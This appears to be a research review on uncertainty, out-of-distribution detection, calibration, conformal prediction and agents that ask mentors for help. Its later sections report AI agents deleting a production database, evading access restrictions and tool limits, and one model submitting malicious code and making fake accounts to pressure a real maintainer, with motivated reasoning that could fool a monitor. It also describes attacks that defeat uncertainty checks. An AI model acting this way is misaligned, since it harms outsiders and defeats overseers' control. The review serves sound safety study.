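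A density model can also be sensitive to the wrong details. Suppose the training photographs show equal numbers of dogs and cats, with the dogs split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among ten. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures this perfectly will rate every dog as more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help it detect an airplane. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a better density model was sometimes a worse detector, and a modern image generator failed badly at detecting unfamiliar textures.

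### Why the usual remedies leave errors

Larger models learn more features, so they have more chances to learn some that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. To estimate how much this could help, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even with the largest model's features, the classifier had an error of more than 5% on a difficult collection of inputs. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which may be slightly too strong, because their classifier could only draw a flat boundary through feature space and a more flexible one might have done better. But real detectors did considerably worse than this classifier, so they could still fail often even if the limit were lower.

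Ensembles measure uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to. As the training data grow, the members of an ensemble tend to settle on the same boundary between cars and trucks, and may then all classify a dog as a truck. Li and colleagues found that more training data made a model with a Bayesian final layer, which keeps a range of possible settings instead of one, worse at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. This argument is strongest for small models, where enough data leave only one good setting. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways and still disagree on other inputs, as the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues did. Ensembles also did well in the 2019 comparison, though mainly on distorted photographs of known classes, where uncertainty about the class is the right thing to measure.

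Developers can instead use outlier exposure, which trains a model to be unsure about examples of unfamiliar inputs. This improved detection in most of Li and colleagues' tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, because the model had learned to be unsure about too many things. It also didn't help with handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

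Adding an explicit "none of these" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. This approach works if developers know roughly which unfamiliar inputs to expect, but a self-driving car keeps meeting new ones.

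A defender of OOD detection could argue that an agent only needs to recognize the inputs it will get wrong, not everything new. One test by Li and colleagues supports this argument. They gave sentences from image captions to a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and whose training data had not included captions. The detectors accepted about 95% of the sentences. But the task was the same, so the model could have been right about many of them, and an alarm for each would have wasted people's time. The argument is weaker for semantic shift, where every answer the model gives is wrong. Errors are also no easier to detect than novelty when the model is confident about both.

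Some dangerous mistakes also happen in situations that look familiar. The command that erased PocketOS's database was an ordinary request to delete a storage volume, and the agent had probably seen many like it in training. The command was dangerous because of a fact about the volume that the agent had not checked.

### Language models under shift

Language models train on far more varied data than image classifiers, but their calibration also gets worse on inputs unlike their training data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested Mistral-7B on unfamiliar questions after the model had been trained on people's preferences. The main problem was overconfidence, which temperature scaling only partly corrected. A new training method brought confidence much closer to accuracy.

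Good calibration on familiar data is a poor guide to which method will work best on unfamiliar data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted confidence scores on mathematics problems in one group of languages, such as Romance languages, and tested them on problems in another. The best version had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. Another version was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than those raw probabilities when the researchers fitted it on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another.

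*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, before reasoning about a question and after answering it. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, its first estimate should be 75% every time, and its second should be high for the six right answers and low for the two wrong ones. On familiar mathematics problems, this halved a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error compared with the best single-estimate method. It also gave the lowest calibration error on two unfamiliar sets, graduate-level science questions and trivia, though not on SimpleQA. Matching each estimate to the right target helped most on unfamiliar questions.

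*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) also reports that its method had lower calibration error than most others at every level of image distortion. It reports effective calibration, too, when a language model trained on easy science questions answered other kinds of questions. These results improve on earlier methods, but a model can do better than others on unfamiliar inputs and still be much less reliable on them than on familiar ones.

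A model's stated confidence can also be far less accurate than other signals it provides. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ten ways of estimating confidence on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The results for four of these methods show how much the choice of method matters.

| Source of the estimate | Calibration error, instruction models | Calibration error, reasoning models | Ranking score, instruction models | Ranking score, reasoning models |
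|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| The probability of the answer's words | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| A score based on the model's attention | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier that reads internal activity | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Here the ranking score compares right and wrong answers. The attention score is almost perfectly calibrated but only slightly better than chance at picking out errors, so it would be nearly useless for deciding when to abstain. SAPLMA is less well calibrated but much more useful for that purpose. It extracted a good deal of information about the models' errors from inside them, so the poor results for stated confidence don't show that the models lacked this information.

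### Inputs chosen to look certain

A detector that works well under natural shift, such as fog, may fail against chosen inputs, because natural shift isn't selected to exploit the detector's weaknesses. Someone who wants to deceive a system can look for inputs that the detector handles badly, and a search for high-scoring plans can find them without anyone intending it.

Hein and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 83% confident on average about images of random noise. After they trained it to be unsure about noise, its average confidence fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. But when they searched near each noise image for the image that made the network most confident, its confidence averaged 98.5%, a failure that a test on random noise alone would have missed.

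When they included the results of such searches in training, the figure fell to 11%, even though testing used a stronger search than training did. This defence also reduced average confidence on real photographs of house numbers from 80% to 26%, but confidence stayed at 76% on photographs from 100 other classes of object. Confidence was harder to reduce on images structured more like the training photographs.

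Attackers can also make a wrong answer look certain. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that used uncertainty to reject 96% of manipulated images and only 1% of genuine ones. A later attack that accounted for the uncertainty check got past it 98% of the time, though it had to change the images a great deal. An attacker may also want to raise uncertainty. If a hospital sends uncertain scans to a doctor, an attacker who makes every scan look uncertain can give the doctor more scans than they have time to review.

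The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on manipulated inputs with the correct labels. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) argues from theory and experiments that this training also limits how far an attacker can move a model's uncertainty in either direction. One reason is that such models are less confident to begin with.

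Separating right answers from wrong ones is a harder test when a model is under attack. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared six kinds of adversarial training, using classifiers that could abstain. More accurate models weren't always better at choosing when to abstain. One newer method raised average accuracy across normal and attacked images from 68.1% to 69.9%, but let slightly more errors through on average across all abstention thresholds. Under attack, three strong defences could answer only 18% to 26% of inputs while keeping their error rate to 5%.

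These findings are compatible with those of Ledda and colleagues. If a model's confidence always stays close to 60%, an attacker can't move it far, but it is also of little use for identifying wrong answers.

Sournac and colleagues then designed a method that trains for both goals. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and training penalizes it if those amounts change much when someone manipulates the image. This raised average accuracy to 71.8%, from 70.3% for the best existing compromise, and reduced the measure of errors let through from 7.7 to 6.5. The improvement held for several kinds of attack, but it was modest, and the new classifier was still wrong about more than 40% of attacked images. The tests used only small photographs and mostly changed each pixel by no more than about 3% of its range. Nobody has shown that the method would protect a language-model agent,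 whose inputs an attacker can rewrite completely.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model is poorly calibrated. An agent could act when the set contains a single answer and ask a person when it contains several.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled photographs that the model didn't train on. The developer gives each one an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label, and sorts the scores. If the 90th smallest is 0.7, the set of labels for a new photograph includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. The new photograph's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old ones, so there is a 90% chance that it falls in the first 90 and the set therefore contains the right label.

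This argument requires the old and new photographs to be exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. It works even if the model is bad, though a bad model produces larger sets. The developer also needs at least 1,999 examples to get an error rate of one in 2,000, the level at which the PocketOS agent should have asked. With fewer examples, the set has to include every possible answer.

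Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee applies only to the average across inputs. Suppose 90% of photographs show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, and the sets contain the right label for 98% of the daytime photographs and 18% of the night ones. The overall rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18%, which equals the guaranteed 90%. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes a known result that no useful method can guarantee the rate for each input without assumptions about the data.

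The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases where the agent acts without asking. Suppose that, of 1,000 sets, 200 contain several answers and always include the right one, while 800 contain a single answer, which is right 700 times. The overall rate is again 90%, but the agent is right only 87.5% of the time when it acts without asking.

If night scenes become as common as daytime ones, the rate falls to 58%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that, in the simplest case, the rate can't fall by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. The distance here is 0.4, because the share of night scenes has risen from 10% to 50%, so the rate can't fall below 50%. This limit is useful only if someone knows how large the shift is. When data change gradually, developers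 can also give older examples less weight. If each step back in time reduces the weight by 1%, an example from 100 steps ago counts for about 37% as much as a new one.

Developers who know exactly how the mixture has changed can restore the full guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how to weight each old example by how much more or less common its kind has become. In the example, night scenes get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and daytime scenes 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Weighting would not help if the old photographs included no night scenes.

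Other methods require less knowledge of the shift but promise less or need other information:

- *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) covers every covariate shift in a class that the developer specifies in advance. It can also handle unknown shifts, but then the rate is no longer exactly the one chosen.
- *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this to shifts in which the relationship between inputs and labels changes too, again within a specified class.
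- *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data from the new situation to estimate how much of the guarantee the shift has removed.
- Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, trained models to make the old and new data look more alike. On six datasets, this brought the gap between promised and actual rates down to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than a worst-case method needs.

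Error rates are much harder to bound when inputs are chosen. Suppose an agent draws 1,000 candidate plans from the same distribution as the labelled examples and keeps one. To hold the error rate for the chosen plan at 1% using the union bound, developers would need a rate of 0.001% per candidate, which takes at least 99,999 labelled examples. This method doesn't work against an attacker who writes inputs from scratch, because those inputs aren't drawn from that distribution.

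## Do AI agents ask for help when they are about to go wrong?

In an experiment with a simple video game, an agent could ask an expert for help, but it mostly asked after it had already run past the coin it should have collected. Recognizing an unfamiliar situation is only useful if the agent stops in time. This agent had learned the wrong goal and had not learned to doubt it.

### A coin in the wrong place

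In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on many different levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

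This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path through the game, τ. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and the other is a mixture of policies that need not pursue anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and, on average,

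p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where the two sides are the probabilities of the path under the first and second mixtures. A character that gets stuck against the first obstacle also earns nothing, but its path doesn't look like the pursuit of a goal, so it is merely incompetent. Langosco and colleagues consider the wrong goal more dangerous, because an agent can use its full abilities to pursue it.

In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it earned a reward only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good habit. When keys became plentiful, the agent routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

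In the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict exactly the same rewards, so by Bayes' theorem no amount of this training should change the odds between them. An agent that kept track of both goals would still be unsure when it met a misplaced coin, and would have good reason to ask for help there because the two goals require different moves. But the usual training method adjusts a single policy until it scores well, without keeping track of possible goals, and running right was probably easier to learn.

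Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is an easy fix for designers who know which two goals the agent might confuse.

### Asking at the wall

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested whether an expert's help could make up for an agent's wrong goal. The researchers trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, and a second, which served as the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with misplaced coins. Whenever the agent asked for help, the expert chose its next move.

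The agent chooses each move at random from a set of probabilities, which it computes from logits as a classifier does. The researchers tried five signs of doubt as triggers for a request:

- the highest probability was low
- the highest logit was low
- the probability of the move it had drawn was low
- the logit of that move was low
- the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, was high

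The researchers set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was lower than in 80% of training steps, which made it ask in nearly 20% of steps on the altered levels. The researchers compared how often the agent got the coin under each trigger at the same rate of asking, instead of penalizing questions.

All five triggers did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent seldom asked for help when it reached the coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, where it had always found the coin in training. The researchers suggest that the agent may have registered that the level was not ending as expected. A plainer explanation is that training levels ended as soon as the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so it had hardly ever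 needed to choose a move while standing there with nothing to collect.

Asking at random worked significantly better than any of the five triggers. Suppose passing the coin takes ten steps and the agent asks for help in 10% of all steps. If it asks at random, there is a 65% chance that the expert chooses at least one move near the coin, whereas if it asks only at the wall, the expert chooses none of those moves.

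The researchers also tried the anomaly detector described earlier, which measures how far an observation lies from the centre of a sphere fitted to the training data. It barely improved on the five triggers when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did about as well as random asking when applied to the agent's internal encoding. Its requests came throughout the level, but the researchers found no connection between them and the coin.

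To see how much better the agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers on the altered levels, which real designers usually couldn't do. At each step, a controller chose whether the agent or the expert should move. The controller that received the game's image called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal encoding, and called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This second controller had learned to call the expert near ledges, where a badly judged jump could carry the character over a coin.

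Both controllers far outscored every other method, so asking for help at the right moments could improve scores a lot. The second controller did not respond to the coin, which is fairly strong evidence that the agent's encoding left the coin out. The agent did not need to represent the coin to do well in training, just as the classifier that encoded dogs and cats alike did not need to separate them.

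The five triggers measured the agent's doubt about its next move, not its goal. An agent that has learned to run right can be quite sure of its next move as it passes a coin. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this, because it changes how often the agent asks for help but not how its doubt when passing the coin ranks against its doubt in other situations.

It is less clear how far this applies to language-model agents. The CoinRun agent knew only the game, whereas a language model has learned about many things that its current task doesn't reward. Developers can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed.

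### Forecasting success before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose problems typically require changes to several files. Three models attempted each task. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points along the way, or after seeing the finished patch (the proposed code change). The second agent could read the code but not run it.

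| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini's forecasts of success averaged 99% before it started a task, which left almost no room to rate one task as harder than another. Its forecasts after the task averaged 77%, but it succeeded on 22% of tasks.

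Claude's forecasts fell during the work whether it was heading for success or failure, so its apparent growing doubt would be a poor signal for when to ask for help. Its confidence fell by 46 percentage points on the tasks it went on to solve and by 38 on those it failed. An operator who stepped in whenever Claude's confidence dropped sharply would have interrupted good work at least as readily as bad.

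Seeing the finished patch didn't help much either. The ranking score, which here compares successes with failures, fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, differences of this size could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a reasonable-looking patch distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent read a tidy patch and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

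Kaddour and colleagues then told the agent doing the final review to look for bugs before giving its forecast, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. In one task where the patch was wrong, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer traced what happened to the new data, found that another part of the program would drop it, and put the chance at 25%.

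Suppose a developer accepts any patch with a forecast chance of success of 70% or more and has a person read the rest. With ordinary reviews, 72% of the failed patches would be accepted unread, compared with 45% with bug-hunting reviews. Bug hunting raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, which is still cheap compared with a programmer's time.

GPT, though, improved only by becoming less confident overall. Its forecasts fell by about 12 points whether or not the patch worked, and simply rescaling the original forecasts gave much better calibration. Rescaling can't improve the ranking of patches, so neither it nor the bug hunt would help a developer pick out GPT's failures. Claude's forecasts fell by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on working ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. This suggests the bug hunt gave these two models some information about their errors, though the differences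 weren't statistically significant.

Getting a second prediction from another company's model before the work began would have added little. All three models made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. The models had a mistake in common, like reward models that all overrate the same answer.

### When agents carry on

An agent that forecasts well also has to stop without prompting, because nobody asks most agents for a forecast while they work. Agents do sometimes stop: Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks. But incident reports also describe agents that carried on when they should have asked.

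Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In the last two, the agent had met an explicit restriction, which is about as clear a cue to ask for help as an agent is likely to get.

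Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases therefore can't show how often Claude stops properly when it meets a restriction. They also don't explain why it carried on.

An agent may carry on, as in the PocketOS accident, because it has no doubts or despite having them. Better calibration would help only in the first case. One way to tell the two cases apart is to give the agent evidence that corrects its estimate and see whether it behaves differently.

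Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models therefore had a fair excuse for misjudging the setting. But when Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. In some of the original incidents, however, the models had tried to stop the task.

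### Asking the model separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a more thorough test after an incident of its own. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

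During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. They recreated the moment before the model submitted the code, with simulated tools and no internet connection. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue from each version of the summary or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

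With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour didn't change, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of those 25 runs.

A mistaken belief can't fully explain this, because evidence strong enough to change the model's answers didn't change its actions. But this doesn't show that the model knew the harm was real and attacked anyway. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. In many runs, the model may never have made the judgment it would have given if asked. The effect on a scheme that relies on doubt is the same either way, because an estimate the model makes only when asked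 won't make it stop.

Before any risky action, a developer could ask a separate copy of the model whether the action would do harm, and block it if the copy says yes. This would have caught many of the attacks in the replay, but probably not the original one, because without the added information Mythos 5 usually didn't recognize the attack as harmful and out of scope even when asked. The copy would also be reading a summary the agent wrote.

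### Reasons that all point one way

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A person who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so finding it should not have changed the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the answers of several models, and Mythos 5 used them most often. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also became more likely to reach that conclusion as the task went on, though it had found no good evidence for it.

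They call this motivated reasoning and suspect it comes from training that rewards finishing the task, though they had too little information about the training to confirm this. If they are right, it is a case of optimized miscalibration. The errors all favoured the belief that let the model carry on, whereas random errors would sometimes have led it to think a simulated person was real. Such errors also make the agent harder to supervise. After a similar incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour because the faulty reasoning made the actions look justified.

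Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the replay frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question's wording. When asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model didn't try, they read its written reasoning to look for the main reason.

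| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
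| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be impractical. A model that stops because it can't open an email account may well continue once it can, so we learn little about an agent's caution from how often it stops unless we know why.

The low rates for the newest Claude models are also hard to interpret. These models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Their restraint may reflect better values or better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's rate is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly said that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

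Hacking exercises reward a model for breaking into systems, and Anthropic thinks behaviour like this is unlikely in ordinary use. Its own review gives that view some support. According to Rijo, Anthropic extended the review to tests in which Claude used the internet for everyday tasks, and by October it had found nothing as severe as the earlier cybersecurity incidents. The review was still unfinished, and it covered harmful actions but not cases where Claude failed to ask a question it should have asked.

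## What can be guaranteed for agents that assume the worst or ask a mentor?

When Mythos 5 carried on with its attack, nothing forced its judgments about harm to affect its actions. Researchers can build that connection into an idealized agent by giving it an exact rule for when to act and when to hand over to a mentor, and then prove what the rule achieves. Most of these agents could not run on a real computer, but the proofs show which assumptions a guarantee requires.

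### Agents that plan for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that judges each plan by the worst result it considers plausible. The agent has a list of world models, each of which gives probabilities for what will follow any action, and a list of models of its mentor. At every step, it does the following:

1. It updates the probability of every model by Bayes' theorem.
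2. It takes the most probable world models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total probability, such as 95%.
3. It calculates each plan's expected reward under each of these models and notes the lowest figure. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If that beats the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if the agent's figure is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

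Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor, and that its probability of handing over falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened, such as the first deletion of a live database. The probability that the agent is ever the one to make E happen for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c is the probability of a twin model divided by that of the true one. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Because E has never happened, no evidence can separate the two models, and c stays constant. While the twin is among the plausible models, any plan that begins with E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or hands over to the mentor. Similar twins let an optimizer exploit a Bayesian imitator,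 but they protect the pessimistic agent because it plans for the worst plausible model instead of averaging over all of them.

Designers don't have to describe E, and nobody has to recognize it when it happens. But the agent must take very improbable models seriously. If w and c are both 0.001, keeping the risk to 1% requires 1 − β to be 0.00000001, so the plausible models must cover 99.999999% of the probability. Letting the mentor act alone for a while gives the agent evidence for the true model. If this evidence raises the model's probability to 50%, covering 99.9995% is enough.

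An example from the same paper shows a gap in this protection. A mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the agent earns 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, heads comes up more than half the time in the long run. Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen when the agent takes part. The theorem still applies, so if the agent is pessimistic enough, the mentor usually makes the choice that triggers E. This is harmless with a coin, but in a more serious case, a mentor who would never cause a disaster alone could unknowingly complete one that the agent had set up.

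*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for a simpler agent. The agent maximizes ordinary expected reward, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, far below the rewards between 0 and 1 that it actually receives. If the best expected value it can find is −1 or lower, a mentor acts in its place for that step. Mentors also take over at random for short stretches, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from them.

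After a long run of good rewards, this agent has little to gain from novelty and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability p to a new event being followed by −L forever, its expected value after the event is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L at one million, a p of about two in a million is enough to bring in a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent is never the first to cause E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

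where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is a constant. This holds with certainty instead of high probability, and it doesn't depend on w. They also prove that the agent does about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, whereas Cohen and Hutter could not say how quickly their agent would catch up.

Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the required L, and a large L makes the agent timid. The expected number of steps on which the agent hands over for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where γ is the weight it gives to reward one step later. With L at one million, γ at 0.99 and w at 0.001, this bound is about 690 million handovers. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything beyond all its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without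 the safety constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

Neither agent can get around its safeguard by searching through more plans, because the prediction of disaster applies to every plan that would cause E. Optimized miscalibration could arise if a trained network replaced the exact calculation. The network would have to preserve probabilities of around two in a million for events that appear nowhere in its data, and networks are often overconfident far from their data. An optimizer would then favour whichever new events the network wrongly rated as safe.

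### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Designers can avoid some of this danger by having the agent copy a person instead of maximizing a reward. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that keeps many models of the person it copies, whom they call the demonstrator. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it:

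P(imitator takes action a) = min P(model takes action a)

These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, one kept model may predict that an engineer will check the settings 90% of the time and delete the volume 10% of the time, while another predicts that she will always check. The minimums are then 90% for checking and 0% for deleting, so the imitator checks with probability 90%, asks with probability 10%, and never deletes the volume on its own initiative.

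As long as the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The probability that the true model ever drops out is at most α/w, where w is now that model's prior. The paper also limits how often the imitator asks. If θ is its probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, then

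E[Σ θ³] ≤ A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The sum runs over the imitator's whole life, so it stays finite only if θ shrinks over time. Cohen and colleagues also prove that any event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. But this limit tightens very slowly, so it is of little use for events that are merely rare.

In practice, the imitator can ask far less than the formula allows. In a simulation, it recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It considered 531,441 models of the travel agent and had to make about 12,000 recommendations. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. With the same settings, the formula allows it to ask at every step for more than 10⁴⁴ steps.

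The imitator managed this with α set to 10⁻¹⁴, which let very improbable models affect its predictions. Its leading model once gave a recommendation a probability of 22%, but the imitator used 11% because a model about four million times less probable assigned that figure.

Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses are that the true demonstrator must be among the models and that designers must choose α well. They suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but designers would have to estimate w without knowing which model is true. The imitator doesn't search for high-scoring plans, so no optimization steers it toward its own errors. Optimization could again exploit miscalibration if another agent maximizes a reward while staying close to the imitator, the use that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later proposed for this kind of design.

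### Keep asking, or almost surely fail

An agent that becomes self-sufficient has to apply what its mentor taught it to situations it never asked about. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied when this is safe. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving all T steps. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

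The assumption that lessons carry over between similar situations has an exact form. If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L × ‖x − x′‖ from what it would be if the agent copied what the mentor would do in x. Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations, and L (unrelated to the −L above) measures how quickly lessons become less reliable as that distance grows.

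Even so, Theorem 4.1 shows that for any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero, worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. This means that in some environments the mentor is certain to survive but the agent is almost certain not to.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 100 times. It has to guess in at least 99% of sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. An average wrong guess carries a risk of one in 40,000, but about 495,000 of them leave the agent with a chance of survival of about four in a million.

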